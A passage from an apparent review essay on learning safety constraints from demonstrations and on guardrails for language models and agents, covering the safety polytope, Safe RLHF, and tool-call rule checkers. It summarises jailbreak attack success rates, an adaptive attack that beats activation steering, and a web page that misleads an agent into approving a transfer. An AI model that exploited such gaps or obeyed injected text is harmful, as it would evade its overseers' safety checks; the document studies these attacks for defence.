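Their simplest example has two actions, such as taking a fast road or a slow one. The fast road is worth 2 units more to the driver, but a traffic scheme lets her use it on at most three days in four. She acts slightly unpredictably, as in maximum-entropy models, so without the scheme she would take the fast road 88% of the time. With the scheme, she takes it 75% of the time.

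A learner that ignored the scheme would conclude that the fast road was worth only $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ units more, because a preference of that size also leads to 75%. A learner that knew about the scheme could conclude only that the difference was at least 1.1. However long it watched the driver, it could not tell 1.1 from 2 or 20. If the city abolished the scheme, she would switch to 88%, but a car with the inferred reward of 1.1 would stay at 75%. Similarly, a penalty learned in one task can fail under new rewards because the expert's behaviour set only a lower bound on it.

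In general, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find three ways to change a reward, besides adding a constant, that leave the expert's behaviour optimal under the known constraints:

- Add bonuses that cancel out over a whole trajectory, which is known as potential shaping.
- Add any positive multiple of a safety cost whose limit the expert has used up.
- Subtract any amount from an action that the expert never takes.

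Only the first remains for a maximum-entropy expert with no active safety limits, because such an expert occasionally takes every action. Active limits add the second. The third is the unvisited road problem applied to rewards.

These changes are harmless as long as nothing else changes. A second theorem shows that if the dynamics may shift slightly and the limits may take any value, the learned reward is reliable only if it equals the true one up to a constant. Demonstrations from one environment are never enough to guarantee this when the learner considers every possible reward function, unless the environment has only one state. If the candidates are restricted beforehand so that no combination of reward features can reproduce potential shaping or a safety cost, the demonstrations determine the reward exactly. Checking that the restriction is tight enough requires knowing the dynamics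 and the constraints.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a 6-by-6 grid with two rewarding cells and limits on visits to two blocks of cells. The learners had the expert's exact behaviour, so there was no sampling error. The table shows how far the learners fell short of the best achievable score, first with the original limits and then without them.

| Learner | Cells that may carry a reward | With the limits | Limits removed |
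|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits | 20 edge cells | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Knows the limits | All 36 | Almost 0 | 0.002 |
| Ignores the limits | 20 edge cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits | All 36 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Only the 20-cell class meets the condition for exact identification, and the reward learned with it was almost perfect. In the last row, where all 36 cells were available, the learner that ignored the limits could build penalties into its reward, and it came close to the expert's score. Those penalties did the most damage once the limits were removed. Closely matching the expert's score was therefore no evidence that the learner had found what the expert wanted.

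The example favours the learner that knows the limits, since a designer rarely knows the exact constraints but nothing about the reward. It still shows why a separate constraint is useful. When the rules change, a designer can edit the constraint directly, which isn't possible if the old rules are mixed into the reward.

### Unsafe, lucky and suboptimal demonstrators

The results so far assume experts who are safe and close to optimal. A single violation is enough to mislead a learner of hard constraints. In the earlier example with three routes, each person avoids cell X with probability 0.213 if it is allowed. If nine out of ten people avoid X and one walks across, the learner has to treat X as allowed, even though nine detours would then be very unlikely.

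A learner that expects occasional violations does better. If it assumes that people break a ban 5% of the time, it finds the ten demonstrations about 44,000 times as likely with a ban on X as without one. But if five of the ten had walked across X, it would favour "allowed" by about 550 to 1. Expecting some violations can correct for a few careless people, but not for a rule that most people ignore. If nearly everyone on a road speeds, their trips are evidence of a higher limit. Tests with deliberately unsafe demonstrations, like those of Hugessen and colleagues, measure how much damage the violations do but don't remove this ambiguity.

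Lucky demonstrators are harder to detect because their records show no accidents. Suppose that overtaking on a blind bend causes a collision 1% of the time. A driver who does it 50 times has a 61% chance of never crashing, in which case her trips make the manoeuvre look safe. If whoever compiles the dataset removes the trips that end in a crash, the remaining trips will look safe however often she overtakes. An observer can correct this by judging the manoeuvre rather than its outcome, as when a person stops a robot before anything has gone wrong.

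A suboptimal demonstrator causes the opposite error, because the learner may take her mistake for a constraint. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, allow for this with a tolerance $\delta$, which is the largest fraction of the best safe return that a demonstrator might have missed. A generated trajectory $\tau$ is suspicious only if

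$$(1-\delta)\, r(\tau) \ge r(\tau_{\text{demo}}),$$

where $r$ is the total reward and $\tau_{\text{demo}}$ is the demonstration from the same starting point. Suppose the short road is worth 10 and the long one 9. With $\delta = 0.05$, the left side is 9.5, so the short road is suspicious. With $\delta = 0.2$, it is 8, and the learner dismisses the detour as a possible mistake. A more forgiving learner infers fewer false constraints but misses any real one that costs the expert little.

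A suspicious trajectory still contains many harmless states. Peng and Billard treat this as positive-unlabelled learning, a kind of machine learning in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest have no labels. The demonstrated states are the positive examples, meaning safe ones, and the states on suspicious trajectories are unlabelled. In each round, their method works as follows:

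1. Train a policy under the current constraint and keep its suspicious trajectories.
2. For each state on them, compute the average distance to the nearest few demonstrated states.
3. Mark the states beyond a chosen distance as unsafe, and add the state on each trajectory that lies closest to those, in case the true boundary is nearer to the demonstrations.
4. Train a classifier on the demonstrated states and on the states marked unsafe in this and earlier rounds.

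ICRL lowers the score of every state that its policy visits. Where the policy and the expert visit the same states, this update conflicts with the one from the demonstrations, and Peng and Billard argue that this can lead ICRL to mark demonstrated states as unsafe. Their method does not lower the scores of states near the demonstrations. It was more accurate than the baselines in four test environments and led to safer policies. In one task, a robot had to reach a target without passing close to or over some cups. An earlier method, *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), trained a classifier to separate demonstrated states from generated ones and then moved the threshold between safe and unsafe.

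The user has to choose the distance in step 3, which amounts to guessing how large the unsafe region is. At zero, the method marks as unsafe nearly everything the demonstrators did not visit. Peng and Billard acknowledge that the distance is tricky to choose, and consider some such setting unavoidable because infinitely many constraints fit the data. Distance is also an imperfect sign of danger. A small hole in the middle of a busy corridor is close to many safe footsteps, so the method could easily overlook it. The method tolerates inefficient demonstrators but requires all of them to be safe.

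### Dangers missing from the data

If demonstrations don't fully identify the constraints, a learner might be able to get more information by querying the expert. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lets the learner observe the expert's action in every state it reaches, and compares ways of choosing which states to visit. One of its two strategies, BEAR, targets the states where the inferred costs are most uncertain. The other, PCSE, considers only policies that might still be optimal, since a constraint matters most where the rewards are high.

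On four small grids, PCSE needed the fewest samples of the six strategies tested. On two of the grids, the inferred constraints never fully matched the true ones. The learner missed forbidden cells that had no effect on the expert's best behaviour, so she would have given the same answers if those cells had been allowed. Asking an expert what she would do therefore doesn't show whether she avoids an option because it is forbidden or because it is not useful.

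A learner can also ask for information that safe demonstrations lack. It can ask whether a state is allowed, which gives it a label for that state, or request demonstrations that should reach the suspected boundary, as Qiu and colleagues do. Asking a person to compare two trajectories can help too, because the one they like less may contain a violation, although they may just have found it slow.

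Rare dangers are the hardest to learn about. A danger that arises on one trip in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from 1,000 recorded trips. Demonstrations can still reflect it if the demonstrators take precautions. Drivers slow down beside parked cars because a child might run out, even if no child appears in the recordings. A learner given the drivers' goal of arriving early can infer a speed limit beside parked cars without the reason for it, much as it can learn the tube around a tree without locating the tree.

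But if the drivers don't know about a danger, such as a new road surface that becomes slippery in the cold, they take no precautions, and no reward or constraint learned from their trips will account for it. Someone has to look for the danger deliberately, by testing or simulating the surface, and then add the failures to the data or write the constraint by hand.

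## Learned safety constraints for language models and AI agents

Researchers have so far tested most of these methods on robots and simulated cars, whose states are positions and speeds. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The next state is always the old text with the new token added at the end, so researchers don't need to learn a model of how actions change the state. Agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a browser or a payment system, lack this advantage because websites and people respond to what they do.

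Most other aspects of learning constraints are harder for language models. There is no agreed way to describe the states. A robot's constraint can refer to distance or speed, but a text has no such obvious measurements, and a single "not" can reverse its meaning. Counting visits to each state, as on a grid, is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ texts of just ten tokens.

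The task reward is usually unknown too. A customer-service worker may not refund a ticket because the company forbids it or because the customer never asked. A learner can't distinguish these cases without information about the worker's goal, which changes with every conversation. Harm also depends on context. For example, information about the maximum dose of a painkiller is useful to a nurse but dangerous to someone planning an overdose.

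Finally, few texts are labelled as safe. CoCoRL, which accepts any mixture of safe demonstrators' behaviour, would need a collection of text with nothing harmful in it. Researchers therefore mostly use labelled examples or comparisons that include harmful answers. Harmful answers are easier to collect than examples of crashes, because a language model can write them in a laboratory without anyone acting on them.

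### The safety polytope

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, look for a safe region in the space of a language model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a text. There is evidence that many concepts correspond to directions in this space, so limiting how far the activations go in one direction might limit one kind of harm. Several such limits together enclose a polytope, a region with flat sides, or facets. The method is called SaP, short for Safety Polytope.

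A small network, the concept encoder, first converts the activations into 16,384 features, most of which training pushes towards zero. Let $f_i$ be the features of example $i$. Facet $k$ has a direction $\phi_k$ and a threshold $\xi_k$, and a text counts as safe if $\phi_k \cdot f_i \le \xi_k$ for all $K$ facets. Training minimises

$$\sum_{i\ \text{safe}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\kappa+\phi_k\cdot f_i-\xi_k\big]_+ \;+\; \sum_{i\ \text{unsafe}}\big[\kappa-\phi_{z(i)}\cdot f_i+\xi_{z(i)}\big]_+$$

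plus two terms that keep the features sparse and the directions small. The brackets $[\cdot]_+$ replace negative numbers with zero. A safe example has to be inside every facet by a margin of $\kappa$, while an unsafe one only has to be outside a single facet, $z(i)$, by the same margin. With a threshold of 5 and a margin of 1, a safe example that scores 3 adds nothing to the loss, and one that scores 4.5 adds 0.5. The facet $z(i)$ is usually the one that the example violates most, but the algorithm reassigns some examples at random so that a few facets don't do all the work.

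CoCoRL inspired SaP, but CoCoRL's guarantee doesn't carry over, because computing a convex hull in thousands of dimensions is infeasible. SaP instead draws boundaries, called facets, between safe and unsafe examples. A text unlike any of the examples can fall on the safe side of every facet, whereas a hull would exclude it. The labels are also coarse, because in the tests against attacks, every token of a harmful answer was labeled unsafe, including harmless opening words.

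Once the polytope exists, SaP checks whether the activations are inside it before the model produces each token. If they are outside, SaP looks for the smallest change that would bring them back inside, and the model continues from the edited activations with its weights unchanged. In practice, Chen and colleagues approximate this change with 100 small adjustments that reduce the sum of the violation and the size of the edit, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. Because the constraint is enforced through a fixed penalty, the edited activations are not guaranteed to end up inside the polytope.

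The experiments tested SaP on three small models against nine attacks, which are methods of getting a model to comply with harmful requests. Some attacks search automatically for strings that break down a model's refusals, and others use prompts that people wrote. For each model, the training data came from the three most successful attacks, excluding an "adaptive" attack used only for testing. The table shows the average attack success rate and the accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. "Refusing" means the model outputs "Sorry" whenever the polytope flags a token.

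| Model | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: steering | Attacks: refusing | MMLU: no defence | MMLU: steering | MMLU: refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 13% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 45.8% | 45.7% | 44.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 56% | 3% | 0.2% | 63.4% | 63.3% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 28% | 12% | 12% | 52.7% | 52.7% | 51.2% |

Qwen2's 12% average includes the adaptive attack, which still succeeded every time with steering, and eight other attacks, which each succeeded less than 1.5% of the time.

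Steering barely lowered MMLU scores, but this may make the polytope look more accurate than it is. Refusing flagged questions instead brought Ministral's score close to the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the polytope flagged many harmless exam questions and that steering changed the activations too little to affect the answers. MMLU is also a weak test of harmless questions on dangerous-sounding subjects, where mistakes are most likely. Chen and colleagues report that under many attacks, especially on Ministral, steering produced incoherent text. Such answers count as successful defences even though they are useless.

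The facets were partly interpretable. Although the training examples were labelled only "safe" or "unsafe", one facet responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and another to bullying. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, trained a separate polytope for each of 14 categories of harm. With better features on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, two facets worked best for 12 of the categories, and accuracy was mostly between 95% and 99%. On Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy ranged from 94% for drug-related content to 69% for misinformation, which is hard to recognise without knowing the facts. These tests used examples from the same source as the training data and did not include attacks.

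### Safe RLHF's cost model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the language model to score well on it. Each choice has to reflect both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict, as when a user asks how to become a serial killer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore collected separate judgements of which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful. People also labelled each answer as safe or harmful.

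The helpfulness choices train a reward model $R$, and the rest trains a cost model $C$. If answer $y_1$ is more harmful than $y_2$, the cost model's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1\,C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2\,C(y_2)\big),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry model again. The other two supply the threshold that comparisons lack, by pushing harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below.

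Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they used a soft constraint on the average cost and enforced it with a Lagrange multiplier. Because costs can be negative, very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. For example, nineteen refusals with a cost of $-1$ each would offset one answer with a cost of 19.

Three rounds of training reduced Alpaca-7B's share of harmful answers on the test prompts from 53% to 2.5%, according to human judges, who also found the answers more helpful. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the training set, so some of the improvement may come from better data.

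Safe RLHF is formally a constrained method, but it learns its cost model much as other methods learn a reward model. Both models are neural networks fitted to people's comparisons, and both can be wrong about answers that nobody compared. The cost model differs in having a meaningful zero and a multiplier that adjusts during training, though the adjustment is optional. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty for the same kind of problem, while *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model writes.

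### Extracting rules for agents and enforcing them

Tool calls are easier to describe than prose. *Soteria* (2026) treats an agent's run as a list of tool calls, each with its inputs and its result, and writes safety rules as logical formulas about that list. For example, an agent may cancel a booking only if it has looked up the same booking first:

$$\forall\, c_1=\text{cancel}(x)\;\;\exists\, c_2=\text{look-up}(x)\;\;\text{with}\;\; c_2 \prec c_1,$$

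where $\prec$ means "happened before". A program can check this without knowing why anyone wanted to cancel. An agent that does nothing also obeys the rule, so *Soteria* has a separate requirement that the run achieve what the user asked for.

Many of these rules start as company policies or regulations. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) uses a language model to turn policy documents into machine-readable rules for existing guardrail software, and developers can rerun the process when a policy changes. *VeriGuard* (2025) uses a plain-language request to generate both a program that enforces it and a set of formal conditions, then verifies that the program meets those conditions. The program may pass verification even if both reflect the same misreading of the request.

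*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) combines documents with labelled examples. GPT-4o extracts rules from the documents and writes them in temporal logic. Some rules are inaccurate or matter less than others, and treating them all as absolute could cause many false alarms, so the system learns a weight for each rule from actions labelled safe or unsafe. It allows an action if taking it scores well enough compared with not taking it. This weighted score is close to a learned penalty.

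On about 3,000 recorded runs across six web environments, ShieldAgent judged roughly 91% correctly, compared with 82% to 83% for two other guardrails that used the same policies. It did less well when it checked each step of a running agent and gave the agent feedback. With ShieldAgent, the share of successfully completed tasks that followed the policies rose from 23% to 51% in the worst environment and from 68% to 81% in the best, so between about a fifth and a half of successful runs still broke a policy.

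Rules can also come from an agent's own records. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, start with rules that experts wrote and revise them using runs that people labelled safe or unsafe. In their running example, the first rule flags every network call:

1. The rule wrongly flags nine safe scripts that download software packages. The learner looks for a property that sets them apart and adds an exception for package managers.
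2. The rule also misses a script that steals passwords by reaching the network in an unusual way. The learner finds that this script reads credentials and contacts an outside server, and adds a second rule for that combination.
3. It stops when no further edit improves the score.

The learner chooses from 16 to 24 properties that programmers have already defined for each domain, so it can't write a rule for a danger that none of them describes. Ma and colleagues tested the revised rules on tasks not used for learning and measured F1 scores of 0.96 for agents that run code and 0.84 for simulated household robots. F1 has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a rule catches most unsafe runs and raises few false alarms. The code test was easier than real work would be, because the prompts for the safe examples asked for code that avoided triggering the security properties. The household test had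 only 30 runs.

*ProbGuard* (2025) groups an agent's situations into a small number of states and learns from recorded runs how often each state leads to the others. It raises an alert when the probability of staying safe falls too low, which can warn of a violation before it happens.

How a rule is phrased affects what happens when information is missing. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, distinguishes preconditions from prohibitions. The precondition "Refund only if the customer has confirmed" blocks the refund when there is no record of a confirmation, while the prohibition "Do not refund if the ticket has been used" allows it when there is no record of use. Preconditions are therefore the preferred form in *NOMOS* for confirmations and permissions. *NOMOS* accepts facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages, so a transfer can't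 be approved just because a malicious web page has misled the agent into believing the user agreed to it.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies the rules while the agent is generating a tool call. It reports that every run on its benchmarks obeyed the rules and none caused harm, with no loss of usefulness compared with other guardrails. Like a proof, such enforcement depends on the quality of its formula, and it also needs the relevant facts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which replays recorded attacks from two benchmarks, finds that the value of such monitoring depends as much on what the records contain as on what the rule language can express. If a log records that an agent sent an email but not where it got the address, no formula can distinguish a requested email from one that an attacker arranged.

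### Written rules and the Model Spec

A company can also write its constraints in ordinary language and train a model to follow them, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* (March 2026) says that models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and should not pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. The limits therefore come from an authority that people can identify and criticise, rather than from the combined judgements of many annotators, as in a cost model.

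A written rule can cover a danger that has never appeared in any data, which demonstrations can't do, but it has to be interpreted. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec keeps firm safety boundaries but drops much of the detailed style guidance. Researchers who build guardrails for agents are turning prose into formulas, while OpenAI is relying more on general principles, which no program can check the way it can check a formula.

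OpenAI has to train a model to follow its Model Spec, and the model may learn the written rules wrongly. A check on tool calls, by contrast, acts on the model directly. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The Spec also includes examples, which can leave a rule as uncertain as demonstrations do. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects that in many of the new examples, any one of several considerations would be enough to settle the answer, so the examples don't show what to do in difficult cases. The demonstration in which the coffee machine was on the way to the goal had the same problem.

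### Optimisation, unfamiliar inputs and new tasks

Dai and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a constraint works better than a penalty in a language model. They kept the same reward and cost models but replaced Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still less well than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. This is good evidence for adjusting the weight during training. We can learn little from it about whether a constraint is harder to exploit, because both versions trained against the same cost model and would share its mistakes.

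Safe RLHF also improved harmlessness much more than ordinary RLHF did, but in this comparison the data differed as well as the method. Annotators agreed with each other 62% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 67% for safety and 69% for helpfulness when they judged these separately. Part of the gain may come from asking annotators clearer questions, which a developer could do without using a constraint.

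Steering tests a learned safety function differently from classification, because it searches for activations that the function scores as safe. Chen, As and Krause repeated their experiment with an ordinary neural network of the same size in place of the polytope. The network was 2 to 6 percentage points better at telling safe activations from unsafe ones, but much worse at steering. When it was used for steering, attacks succeeded 5% of the time on Llama2, 41% on Ministral and 16% on Qwen2. One type of attack on Ministral succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 48% with no defence. This may be because the search found activations that the network scored as safe but that still led to harmful text. The results suggest that accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor guide to how a learned safety function holds up under optimisation. They favour simple boundaries over flexible ones, but both were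 learned from the same labels and neither was a reward model.

The results on unfamiliar inputs are mixed. A polytope trained on three attack methods also stopped most of the others, apart from the adaptive attack on Qwen2. But the main attack strings, for both training and testing, existed before the polytope was trained, so an attacker who targeted the polytope itself might do better. Safe RLHF's cost model classified answers as safe or harmful with 96% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two, after researchers had begun adding their own attacks. Preconditions on tool calls are the most cautious of these methods with unfamiliar inputs because they block any call the records don't support, but they work only where a developer has identified the action and the facts it requires.

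For new tasks, explicit rules have the same advantage as in robotics, where a ban still holds when a new reward would outweigh an old penalty. The rule about looking up a booking applies whatever the user wants and however much the agent would gain by skipping it. There is less experimental evidence. Ma and colleagues compared their rules with a language model that classified new runs after seeing ten of the labelled ones, and reported F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.93 for the rules and 0.81 and 0.88 for the classifier. However, the rules' scores are identical to those on the runs used to revise them, and the household results cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset. On household tasks that were actually held out, the rules scored 0.84, but there is no classifier score for the same split. Ten practitioners found the rules much easier to correct, which matters when an agent gets new tools.

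None of these experiments trains a single reward model and separate reward and cost models on the same human judgements, then compares how much harm independent judges find as optimisation increases. None varies how much an agent gains by breaking a rule, as Yue and colleagues did on their grids. The tests of Safe RLHF and the safety polytope also used models with at most 8 billion parameters. These models are far less capable than today's leading systems, and so less able to find gaps in a learned constraint.
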